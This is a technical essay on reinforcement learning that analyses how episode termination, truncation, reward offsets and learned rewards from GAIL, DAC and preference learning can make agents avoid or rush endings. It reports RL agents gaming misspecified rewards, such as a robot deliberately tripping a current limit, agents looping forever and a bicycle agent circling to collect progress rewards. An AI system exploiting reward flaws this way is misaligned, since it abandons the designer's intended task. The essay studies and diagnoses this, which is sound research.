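He also tried a real robot, a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar, which had to swing as one piece. Its reward was always negative and did not depend on current, but the episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after the ending was set to zero, the robot learned to trip the current limit as fast as possible. When the algorithm ignored the ending, the robot kept tripping the limit because nothing in its targets penalized this. Only deliberate underestimation produced the swinging.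 Each method had only three training runs, but the three outcomes match what we would expect from the arithmetic of endings.

### Did the offsets leave the task unchanged?

Kobayashi states that his offsets should not change the optimal policy, citing a theorem on reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards. This is wrong for Pendulum if the value after a fall is set to zero. He subtracted the highest possible reward, so perfect balance earns 0 per step and anything less loses points. In an illustrative case, an agent that balances well but loses 0.1 per step has a value of −10 at γ = 0.99. If it can fall over in five steps, losing 1 per step, falling is worth about −4.9. An agent that prefers to fall would then be valuing the shifted reward correctly.

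De Asis and colleagues use the same theorem to show that a constant offset also needs a correction at the end. The theorem guarantees an unchanged optimal policy only if the final step includes the correction for everything that would have followed.

Kobayashi's statement is true of a different task, in which the pendulum keeps earning low rewards after it falls. He probably has this task in mind, since he regards the ending as an interruption. Zero is then the wrong learning target, and it is fair to call the result an overestimate. The failure is a wrong estimate if the designer meant the task to continue after the fall, and a wrong reward if the designer meant the fall to end it.

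### Why Reacher went wrong

For Reacher with positive rewards, Kobayashi suggests that the agent reached the goal but kept exploring. This would be a direct case of ranking continuing above finishing only if that suggestion is right and the episode ends when the arm succeeds.

The standard MuJoCo task has no such ending. According to *Reacher*, a page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for its Gymnasium library of test environments, the task "never terminates" and is cut off after 50 steps. The page for the previous version lists only one cause of termination, a state value that is no longer finite. An arm that reaches the target early keeps earning rewards until time runs out. FetchReach, a reaching task for a larger simulated robot, also has no termination and a 50-step limit, according to the Farama Foundation documentation. Unless Kobayashi altered the environment, his MuJoCo agent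 could not have rejected a successful ending.

The time limit is a better explanation. All episodes have the same length, so an offset of 10 favours no policy over another, but it makes the value of a state depend heavily on the time remaining. If γ is 0.99 and the value after the cut-off is zero, the offset alone is worth about 395 with 50 steps left and 10 with one step left. Reacher's own reward is usually a fraction of a unit per step. An agent that cannot observe the time remaining has to give an arm position the same value at very different times, and the differences between good and bad positions are hard to detect among these much larger ones.

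This fits the results. By Kobayashi's account, zero handling had no such trouble in the MuJoCo version with its original negative rewards, which needed no offset, but it did when 10 was added to them. In PyBullet, he tried shifting the rewards by 10 in each direction, and both shifts went badly. If the PyBullet task also runs to a fixed time limit, the size of the shift explains the results better than its sign. Ignoring the ending removes the dependence on the clock, and both algorithms learned Reacher reliably that way. A direct test would be to show the agent the remaining time and change nothing else.

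### Time limits that belong to the task and time limits that don't

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues study this confusion in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In some tasks, the agent should do as well as it can before a deadline. In others, the designer resets the environment periodically to give the agent varied experience, but the agent should behave as if the task could go on indefinitely. The two kinds of task need different learning targets.

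Their clearest example is a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying put gives 0. An episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps. The agent starts at a random position and uses tabular Q-learning with γ = 0.99.

A standard agent treats the time limit as an ordinary ending and doesn't know how many steps remain. Next to the large goal, its value settles at 49. For positions further away, one update in three comes from a last step and has no future value in it, so the value settles at

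v(s) = −1 + ⅔ · 0.99 · v(s′),

where s′ is the best neighbouring position. This gives about 31 at two steps from the large goal, 20 at three and 12 at four. But no agent can cover four steps in an episode of three. If the other goal is out of reach too, the best it can do is stay put and score 0. The agent ends up always heading for the nearest goal, even without enough time to get there. Bootstrapping has joined up pieces of different episodes into a journey that no single episode allows.

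One fix is to tell the agent how much time is left, which Pardo and colleagues call time-awareness. The agent then learns a separate value for each number of remaining steps. It goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays where it is, which is the best policy if the three-step deadline is real.

If the deadline exists only for training, partial-episode bootstrapping fixes the problem. When time runs out, the target still includes the estimated value of the last state, as it would after any other step. Each extra step toward the large goal then lowers the value by only about 1.5, and the agent heads for the reward of 50 from every position.

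The same environment with the same rewards therefore has two different best policies, depending on what the cut-off means. In a second example, the agent can stay in a safe state for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap that gives 1 on entry and −1 at every later step. If the cut-off is a real deadline, the agent should wait until the last moment and then jump. An agent that can't observe the time can't learn this, and its best policy is never to jump.

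Pardo and colleagues then ran PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time in the agent's input. Including it significantly improved performance and stability, especially without discounting, where the standard version often diverged. In one undiscounted task, the standard version trained a one-legged robot called Hopper to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright, although its task was to move forward. With a deadline of 300 steps, the time-aware version learned to hop forward and lunge at the end.

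Throwing itself forward is a bad habit for a robot that is supposed to keep going. In experiments on continuing movement, Hopper and a two-legged walker trained in episodes of 300 steps and were tested for up to a million. Bootstrapping at the cut-off clearly beat the standard method. Even with training episodes of 200 steps, Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for a single target, and tests lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off reached far more targets.

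### What happens when the label is wrong

When the algorithm wrongly treats a time limit as a real ending, it counts the rewards that would have followed as zero. Whether this makes continuing look better or worse depends on the sign of those rewards.

Take a maze with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a cut-off after 200 steps. Standing still forever is truly worth −100, so any exit is worth walking to. Now suppose the agent stands still through whole episodes, and the algorithm treats each cut-off as an ending. One update in 200 has a target of −1 with nothing after it, and the value of standing still settles at

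−1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ −66.9.

An accurately valued route to an exit 110 or more steps away now ranks lower than standing still, because the timeout counts as an ending that the agent can reach without moving. The error sustains itself, since an agent that stands still has all its cut-offs at that position. If cut-offs were spread evenly over every position, they would lower the effective discount factor everywhere and this reversal would not occur.

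With positive rewards, the same mistake makes continuing look worse. In the one-state example, a reward of 0.012 per step for waiting makes endless waiting worth 1.2, more than the 1 for finishing. An agent that has waited through many 200-step episodes will value waiting at only about 0.80, so it will finish. The labelling error hides the fault in the reward, at least until cut-offs become rare and the estimate rises again. Correcting the label may therefore make a working agent start to wait instead of finishing.

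Pardo and colleagues found another problem when agents learn from stored experience. They repeated an earlier grid experiment, with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, in which performance fell quickly as the memory grew. An agent runs out of time more or less often as its behaviour changes, so old cut-offs in the memory don't reflect how often it does so now. When they bootstrapped at the limit, learning was much faster and memory size made almost no difference.

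The opposite error is to bootstrap through a real completion. The target for the finishing action then includes the network's estimate for the final state, which no training example corrects because the agent never acts from there. Suppose the network gives the final state the same value as the one before it. In the maze with −1 per step, the finishing action is then valued like any other step, and its value drifts toward −100 along with the rest. The agent's values no longer favor reaching the goal, because its only benefit was that the penalties stopped.

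If the task instead gives a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 for waiting, the same error raises the value of finishing to 100 and the value of waiting to 99, as though the agent could collect the reward again at every step. Finishing still ranks higher, by 1 instead of 0.01, so the agent may behave perfectly even though its values are far too high. That result depends entirely on how the network extrapolates to the final state. If the network treated that state as worthless or harmful, finishing could rank last.

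### Termination and truncation in current software

The Gymnasium library now gives these endings separate names. In Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, termination means that the agent has reached a terminal state in the definition of the task, such as success, failure or a fall. Truncation means that something outside the task has stopped the episode, such as a time limit or a robot leaving its permitted area. The target is

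r + γ · (1 − terminated) · V(s′),

where "terminated" is 1 for a termination and 0 otherwise. The future value disappears at a termination and stays at a truncation.

Older versions of the library reported a single signal, "done", for both endings. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was responsible, but many programmers didn't know about it. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes a July 2022 check of the first four tutorials that Google returned for "DQN tutorial". Only one handled the two endings correctly. From version 0.26 onward, the library returns two signals. Its developers chose a change that breaks old code because a compatible one would have let the mistake continue unnoticed. A deadline that is part of the task counts as a termination, and the agent then needs the remaining time in its observations, which a wrapper in the library can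 add.

These labels determine whether an algorithm counts future reward, but they don't set the value of an ending. If the current limit for Kobayashi's overheating robot is labeled a termination and rewards are negative, the robot seeks the limit out, while a truncation label gives it no reason to avoid the limit. The designer needed to give that ending a low value, either through a penalty in the reward or through a terminal value below the values of normal operation.

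Kobayashi's deliberate underestimation sets such a value automatically. He derives it heuristically by imagining that the agent reaches an absorbing state in two steps. The reduction is smaller when the robot is nearly at rest at the end, which limits needless exploration. A parameter controls the overall strength of the reduction, and at zero strength the method ignores the ending.

For a successful ending, pushing the value down is a step in the wrong direction. If v is the value after the ending, the finishing margin in the one-state example is

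(1−γ)(R + γv) − c.

With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and c = 0, a v of −0.5 cuts the margin for finishing from 0.01 to about 0.005. If v is below about −1.01, the agent never finishes. In Kobayashi's method, v starts from the estimate for the last state, so when rewards are positive it may still be well above zero, and the margin may be larger than under the usual treatment. But a success that ends abruptly, such as a ball crossing a line at speed, would lose more value than one that ends at rest, for reasons unrelated to the task. Kobayashi leaves open which endings the method should cover. Failures seem the natural choice, but someone would then have to tell the algorithm which endings are failures, and could specify their value at the same time.

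### Offsets as a change of starting values

Some researchers deliberately add a constant b to every reward. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) argue in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that this is equivalent to changing the agent's initial values. A new network usually predicts values near zero. If episodes never end, adding b raises all the correct values by b/(1−γ), which lowers the network's initial predictions relative to them by the same amount. A positive shift therefore makes untried actions look bad and keeps the agent close to what it knows. A negative shift makes untried actions look good and drives exploration.

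Their experiments support both predictions. In offline learning, a positive shift improved two existing algorithms and a negative one hurt them. In exploration tasks, a shift of −0.5 helped a deep Q-network find the goal. They also trained three value networks on the same experience, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and picked one at random to guide each policy update. This method beat the standard TD3 algorithm in all five simulated locomotion tasks.

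To prove that the shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged, Sun and colleagues add b/(1−γ) to the value of every action, which is correct only if no action ends the episode. Yet their motivating example is a maze with a goal, and their exploration tests include MountainCar, where the episode stops at the goal. In such a task, a shift also changes the finishing margin. With R = 1, c = 0 and γ = 0.99, an offset of −0.5 raises the margin from 0.01 to 0.505. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger incentive to finish instead of from better exploration, and their results do not separate the two effects.

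A positive offset of 0.5 in the same task would make finishing worth 1.5 and endless waiting worth 50. This would do no harm in many locomotion tasks, where the usual ending is a fall and the agent should be rewarded for staying up. In a task that ends in success, it would teach the agent to avoid finishing. The offset's effect on the margin between finishing and waiting also persists through training, while the effect of the starting values fades.

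### Subtracting the average reward

*Reward Centering* (2024) proposes choosing the offset from data, by having the agent estimate its average reward and subtract it from every reward it receives. In a task that never ends, the average reward adds the same constant to every state's value, equal to the average divided by 1−γ. For an average reward of 10 and γ = 0.99, this constant is 1,000. A network that has to learn such a large constant can easily misestimate the small differences in value that determine which action is best. Subtracting the average reward removes most of the constant.

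Centering works well in tasks that never terminate. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added it to several deep learning algorithms on simulated robots, and reward per step improved by an average of about 9 to 158 per cent, depending on the algorithm.

In a task that ends, centering rewards can remove the incentive to finish. With a reward of −1 per step until the exit, the average reward b is −1, and subtracting it leaves 0 on every step, so finishing and waiting are both worth 0. The correction for the absorbing state restores that incentive. At γ = 0.9, De Asis and colleagues' rule subtracts b/(1−γ) = −10 from the final step's original reward, changing it from −1 to 9. Finishing is then worth 9, and waiting one step first is worth 8.1. The difference of 0.9 is the same as before centering, when finishing was worth −1 and waiting one step first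 was worth −1.9.

The test of the corrected method used a 10 by 10 grid, with 100 runs for each setting and γ = 0.9. With a reward of −1 per step, the agent completed episodes at a much higher rate than under ordinary Q-learning. With a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 before it, there was little difference. This would be expected if centering helps mainly by reducing how far the estimates must move from their initial values. The completion rate is a useful measure here because an agent that reached the exit but delayed finishing would complete fewer episodes.

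In larger tests with neural networks, centering improved performance on four of five small video games and two of five simulated robots, and did about as well as the original algorithms on the rest. De Asis and colleagues tuned how fast the average adapts for each case, and setting that speed to zero recovers the original algorithm. This partly explains why centering never did noticeably worse.

The average also keeps changing while the agent learns. Any fixed b, even a badly wrong one, gives the right margin as long as every estimate uses it. But the agent updates its estimate for finishing only when it finishes. In the one-state example with γ = 0.99, if b has fallen by more than 0.01 since the agent last finished, the current target for waiting can settle above the outdated estimate for finishing. The two aren't comparable until the agent finishes again, perhaps by a random action.

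Without discounting, b/(1−γ) has no finite value, so De Asis and colleagues subtract b only once, from the reward on the final step. They prove that the estimates converge for a fixed policy and a linear approximator, assuming that the policy keeps ending episodes. That assumption does not cover an agent that can wait forever. With R = 1 and b = 2, such an agent would receive −1 for finishing and could avoid the subtraction by never finishing.

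## Rewards learned from demonstrations and preferences

Some goals are hard to write down as a reward function, so designers have an algorithm learn the reward from people, who either demonstrate the task or choose which of two short recordings of behaviour they prefer. The learned reward may rank individual steps sensibly but still be too high or too low overall, because its overall level often depends on the choice of formula or on chance. When the value after an episode ends is zero, that level can determine whether the agent finishes the task.

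### How a discriminator supplies the reward

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent using recorded steps from an expert, where a step is a state and the action taken in it. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. For each step it outputs D, the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. The agent receives a reward that normally rises with D, so it learns to behave like the expert. The agent's policy and the discriminator train in turn. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016.

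Three formulas for turning D into a reward are common:

- −log(1−D), which is never negative;
- log D, which is never positive;
- log D − log(1−D), which is positive when D is above one half and negative when it is below.

The signs follow from D being a probability, since the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is never positive. At D = 0.5, when the discriminator can't distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, the formulas give 0.693, −0.693 and 0 (with natural logarithms). All three rise with D, so they give the same ranking of which steps look more like the expert's, but they differ in whether an extra step increases the total reward.

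*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the two resulting faults survival bias and termination bias. With −log(1−D), each further step adds reward and ending the episode adds none, so the agent learns to prolong the episode. The reward log D is negative at every step, so the agent learns to end the episode early. Suppose an agent is 50 steps from the goal and imitates the expert so well that D is 0.5 all the way. At γ = 0.99, its return under log D is about −27.4. If it can instead end the episode at once through a failure for which D is only 0.01, its return is −4.6. The failure has the higher return, even though the discriminator correctly rates it as unlike the expert.

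### A loop that pays

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with three states, here called start, middle and goal. The only action at the start leads to the middle. From there the agent can enter the goal, which ends the episode, or go back to the start. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps, while an agent that goes back once before finishing takes four.

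The optimal discriminator sets D to the expert's share of a step divided by the sum of the expert's and the agent's shares. This gives the following rewards.

| Step | Expert's share | Agent's share | D | −log(1−D) | log D | log D − log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 | −0.405 | 0.693 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

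Take the column for −log(1−D). Going back earns nothing, but it lets the agent repeat the rewarded step from the start. Let r₁ be the reward for that step and r₂ the reward for entering the goal. From the middle, finishing is worth r₂. Going round once and then finishing is worth γr₁ + γ²r₂. Finishing therefore ranks higher only if

r₁ < r₂ · (1−γ²)/γ.

At γ = 0.99, r₁ would have to be below about 0.02 of r₂. The actual ratio is 0.693/1.099, or 0.63, which is about thirty times too high. Finishing is worth 1.1, while looping forever is worth 34.5. (The paper prints the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same factor and leaves the ratio alone.)

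These rewards are right for an agent that loops once. The discriminator keeps learning if the agent loops more, but in this example that can hardly make looping less rewarding. The step from start to middle always makes up half of the agent's steps, just as it does for the expert, so D stays at one half for that step and the reward stays at 0.693. The reward for the step back is already zero and can't go lower. Only the goal step's reward changes. For an agent that loops n times per episode, D for that step is (n+1)/(n+2) and the reward is log(n+2), which is about 4.6 for 100 loops. Finishing ranks first only if this reward reaches about 34.5, which takes around 10¹⁵ loops.

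If the agent never finishes, the ideal reward for finishing is infinite, but in practice programmers cap it. Jena and colleagues' version of the formula replaces 1−D with a small number ε whenever 1−D is less than ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the highest possible reward is 18.4, which is still too little. Perfect imitation doesn't help either. If the agent copies the expert exactly, D = 0.5 on both of the expert's steps, so r₁ and r₂ are equal, and going back becomes worthwhile as long as its reward is about zero. Kostrikov and colleagues' argument therefore still holds when the discriminator adapts.

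Jena and colleagues reach the same result for expert paths of any length. They assume an idealised discriminator that gives a reward of R for every expert action and zero for any other. An agent one step from the goal can alternate between a wrong action and a right one, which earns a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ exceeds 0.618, as almost every discount factor used in practice does.

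In each of these cases, the agent would still loop even if the critic estimated the loop's return perfectly, so critic error isn't the cause.

### What a constant reward can teach

Survival bias can also make an imitation algorithm look better than it is. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has to move forward, and an episode ends early if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it with the reward −log(1−D), using a fixed, untrained discriminator that output 0.5 at every step. The agent received the same positive reward whatever it did, and no information about the expert. It still reached an episode reward of around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's and higher than that of behavioural cloning, which learns to copy the expert's actions from the recordings. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned much from the demonstrations.

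The same formula failed on two tasks where the agent had to finish quickly. In one, a simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People demonstrated both tasks using a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller, but even with 600 demonstrations, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour.

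Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), gives the time after the end a learned reward in place of the usual zero. The algorithm adds a step in an absorbing state to every finished episode, both the expert's and the agent's. An extra input to the discriminator marks this state, and all other inputs are zero there. The discriminator then rates being finished in the same way as it rates any other step. If r_abs is the resulting reward, the finishing action is worth

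r + γ · r_abs/(1−γ).

This is the earlier correction for a reward offset, except that the algorithm learns the amount. Computing the value directly from the formula was much less stable than letting the critic learn it through ordinary updates.

In the three-state example, adding one step per episode changes all the shares. For the agent that loops once, −log(1−D) becomes 0.606 for the step from the start, and 0.981 both for entering the goal and for each step after the end. Finishing is now worth about 98, and looping forever is worth 30. Finishing also beats looping once more by about 1.35, which is not a narrow lead.

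On the Kuka tasks, DAC quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. But the published algorithm uses log D − log(1−D) as its reward, while the failed runs used −log(1−D). If the successful Kuka runs followed the published algorithm, they differed from the failed runs in the reward formula as well as in the learned reward after the episode ends, so the learned reward may not be the only reason they succeeded.

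### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena and colleagues propose changing only the reward formula and leaving the value after the episode ends at zero. They use log D − log(1−D), which they call a neutral reward function because it can be positive or negative. In their idealised case, an expert action earns R and any other action earns −R. At γ = 0.99, an agent that forever alternates between the two kinds of action near the goal gets a return of about −0.5R, while finishing brings R.

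Looping forever isn't the best alternative, though. An agent that steps back once, returns and then finishes gets

−R + γR + γ²R ≈ 0.970R.

Finishing therefore beats looping by only about 0.03R, and a modest estimation error could reverse that ranking. The argument also assumes that a loop contains as many wrong actions as right ones. If a single wrong action returns the agent to the start of a long expert path, the agent receives −R once and R many times, so looping again has the higher return. A real discriminator could prevent this by giving the wrong action a very low D.

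They tested the formulas on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. The other three tasks can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, and the agent succeeds only if it has already opened the red one. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or steps in lava. The agents learned from 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. The table gives the share of test episodes in which they succeeded.

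| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1−D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The first row is the clearest evidence of survival bias in these experiments. With the −log(1−D) reward, episodes always ran to the time limit. With a constant negative reward, which contains no information about the task, the agent solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalties there.

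DAC's score of 0.26 on GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues had predicted such a failure. DAC represents every ending by the same absorbing state, so opening the wrong door leads to the same large value as opening the right one. Only the reward for the last step can distinguish the two. However, the score comes from a reimplementation of DAC that uses a different learning algorithm from the original.

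The advantage of the neutral reward over log D is less certain. Each figure is based on 60 episodes from three training runs, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.91 is about five episodes.

### When the neutral reward isn't neutral

A reward formula that can give either sign may still be negative on average. For an ideal discriminator, log D − log(1−D) is the logarithm of a ratio: how often the expert takes a step, divided by how often the agent does. Averaged over the agent's own steps, this equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists the formula under this divergence. Because the divergence is positive unless the two distributions match, the average reward stays negative until the agent matches the expert. It can be very negative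 early in training, when the two are easy to tell apart.

This is a problem when episodes end in failure. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, train simulated road users with this reward, and a vehicle's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road. They report that the negative average often drives agents to end their episodes as fast as possible. An earlier project dealt with this by adding 5 to every reward. But a stronger discriminator gives lower rewards, so with the same offset its agents have less reason to avoid a crash, even if it evaluates their driving more accurately. The 2025 method instead recalculates the offset in each round of training, as a chosen target minus the current average reward.

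Konstantinidis and colleagues say that adding a positive constant to the reward encourages survival without changing which behaviour scores best under the discriminator. Like any constant offset when episodes vary in length, it changes which behaviour brings the highest return, but the change is welcome here because episodes end in crashes or departures from the road.

The reward's level also drifts as the discriminator improves. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) points out that a perfect discriminator pushes log D toward log 0, which makes policy updates arbitrary. Smaller shifts can leave the value estimate for finishing out of date, as with reward centering.

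A reward that can be either positive or negative does not guarantee the right ranking either. Chirra and colleagues also list the reward formula from an algorithm called FAIRL, −ℓeˡ, where ℓ is the logarithm of the same ratio of shares and eˡ is the ratio itself. This formula penalises steps that the expert takes more often than the agent does. For the agent that loops once in the three-state example, entering the goal earns −1.39 and both other steps earn 0. If everything after the end counts as zero, looping forever ranks above finishing, at least until the agent's behaviour and the discriminator change.

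Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people think. With PPO and five expert recordings, the reward −log(1−D) came close to the expert's performance or exceeded it on all six control tasks. The neutral reward scored near 0 on three walking robots, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, on a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's level.

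The choice of tasks explains much of this. Ant, Hopper and Walker2d end early when the robot falls or leaves its permitted range, so a bias toward surviving helps. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, which run to a fixed time limit, all three common formulas scored between 0.89 and 1.11. The usual control benchmarks therefore rarely expose survival bias, and these results provide little evidence about tasks that end in success. Too much survival reward can hurt performance even on walking tasks. Another of Wang's formulas gives a reward of e raised to the power D, which is at least 1 for every step, however different the step is from the expert's. It scored 0.56 on Hopper and about 0 on Ant.

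### Tests that isolate the bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks in which almost nothing except this bias can affect the score. The agent can move back and forth between two states until it reaches a ten-step limit, or stop early by entering a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should stop. The imitation algorithms don't receive these rewards and have to infer what to do from an expert.

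In a test of three public implementations of GAIL, with 15 runs each, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. A researcher who tried only one of the tasks could therefore conclude that an implementation was excellent or useless. Success on either task is good evidence of imitation only if the algorithm also succeeds on the other.

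Freire and colleagues also tested an algorithm that learns its reward from preferences. Its performance on these tasks ranged from expert level to random across runs, but this failure has a different cause.

### Why comparisons leave a constant open

In preference learning, a person looks at two segments of behaviour and picks the better one. The usual model assumes that the choice depends on the total reward in each segment. The probability of preferring segment A to segment B is

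1/(1 + e^−(S_A − S_B)),

where S_A and S_B are the two totals. The algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely.

If two segments each have three steps, adding a constant k to every reward raises both totals by 3k. The difference between the totals stays the same, and so does the probability of each choice, so the comparisons give no information about k, no matter how many there are. If one segment had three steps and the other five, the difference would change by 2k, and the choices would give some information about k. But algorithms commonly compare segments of equal length.

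The unknown constant offsets the reward, so it can reverse the ranking of finishing and continuing whenever the agent can finish early. Two learned rewards can therefore fit every human choice equally well, even though one leads the agent to finish and the other to wait forever.

The early-termination tasks are an extreme case. Every step has the same true reward, so any two segments of equal length tie. The comparisons therefore give the algorithm no information. The learned reward stays at the level set by the network's random initial weights, which is why some runs matched the expert by luck.

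Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) describe a partial remedy in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. When a segment reaches the end of the task, they fill its remaining steps with transitions in an absorbing state, whose reward is fixed at zero. A segment that finishes on its first step then includes k once, while a segment of three waits includes it three times, so comparing the two gives evidence about k.

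### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge segments by total reward. They propose that people respond instead to regret, meaning how far each decision falls short of the best one available. For example, if every step has a reward of −1, a two-step route toward the goal and a two-step route away from it both total −2, yet most people would prefer the first.

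If this is right, an algorithm that assumes total reward learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is the value of an action minus the value of the best action in that state, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. In the one-state example, finishing has a value of 1 and waiting 0.99, so their advantages are 0 and −0.01.

Knox and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. The agent can even learn faster, because each reward already shows which action is best. Errors in the learned advantages cause the problem. If an error adds 0.02 to both numbers in the example, every equal-length comparison stays the same, but finishing now earns 0.02 once, while waiting earns 0.01 at every step, or 1 in total. An agent that simply took the action with the highest learned advantage would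 still finish, because adding a constant to both doesn't change their order. Knox and colleagues recommend this simpler use, which involves no further summing of rewards.

The experiments used small grid worlds and computer-generated preferences based on regret. Absorbing-state steps brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to the correct value of 0, but not all the way. The paper is inconsistent about which agents benefited. Its discussion attributes the benefit to agents that treat the advantage as a reward, as the theory predicts, while a figure caption attributes it to agents that act on the advantage directly. The caption's labels may be swapped.

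A further experiment tested when the two uses lead to different results. Without discounting, an agent that can go round a loop with a positive total reward will never stop, and one whose loops all have negative totals will always try to stop. Knox and colleagues used the best loop's learned total and whether the true task favours stopping to predict which use would do better. Across 1,080 trials in 90 grid worlds, the two uses performed differently in only 75. The prediction was correct in 73 of those, and in the other two, both uses did almost as well as possible.

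So the mistake is often harmless, and when it does cause harm, the reason is nearly always a loop whose total reward is wrongly positive or wrongly negative. Knox and colleagues couldn't predict the sign of a loop's total reward. They conclude that an arbitrary bias toward or away from termination remains common even with absorbing-state steps.

### Fixed lengths as a way around the problem

Recent work mostly avoids the constant instead of learning it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that a policy derived from a poorly learned reward can avoid terminal states forever, which makes its true return minus infinity. Its experiments use a discount factor of 0.999, as Knox and colleagues' did. Discounting keeps returns finite, but waiting can still rank above finishing.

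Another common solution is to make every episode equally long. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers adopted this partly because preference learning did so badly otherwise. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) helps explain why it works. Even complete knowledge of the expert's policy and the environment doesn't reveal the true reward, but the paper shows that a shaped version is enough. Shaping means adding to each step's reward the change in some quantity, called a potential, over that step. The potential must be zero after the last step. In an episode of fixed length, adding a constant k per step counts as shaping, with a potential of −k times the number of steps left. If the agent can finish early, the potential at that ending isn't zero, so the guarantee no longer covers the constant.

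Fixed-length episodes aren't always practical. Chirra and colleagues used 1,000-step episodes for their simulated robots but not for MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, because fixed lengths significantly reduced performance there. An agent that trains only in fixed-length episodes also can never finish early. If someone later uses its learned reward in a task with a real ending, the constant added to the reward can determine whether the agent finishes, even though it made no difference in training.

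## Reward shaping that pays for not arriving

People who write a reward function by hand can also make a loop worth more than finishing, usually while trying to speed up learning. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else describes many tasks exactly, but an agent that starts by acting randomly may not succeed for a very long time, and until then it has no reward to learn from. As Booth, Knox and colleagues describe, experts often replace such a sparse reward with a dense one that gives feedback along the way, using trial and error to find a version that works. If the agent can collect these intermediate rewards repeatedly, their total can exceed the reward for completing the task.

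### Progress rewards that the agent can collect again

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting rewards on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

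Suppose an agent with accurate values earns 1 for every metre of progress towards the goal, loses nothing for moving away, rides one metre per step and uses γ = 0.999. If it circles, it makes two radii of progress on each lap of 2π radii, so its average reward is about 0.32 per step, and circling forever has a value of about 320. Riding straight to a goal 300 metres away has a value of about 260, plus the discounted reward for arriving. Circling therefore has the higher value unless the reward for arriving is more than about 80 before discounting.

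Even under this reward, the agent could have earned more than it did by circling near the start. Riding straight earns 1 per step, so an agent with perfect values would ride most of the way and then circle close to the goal. The reward explains why the agent didn't arrive, but it probably circled near the start because it had learned so little by then.

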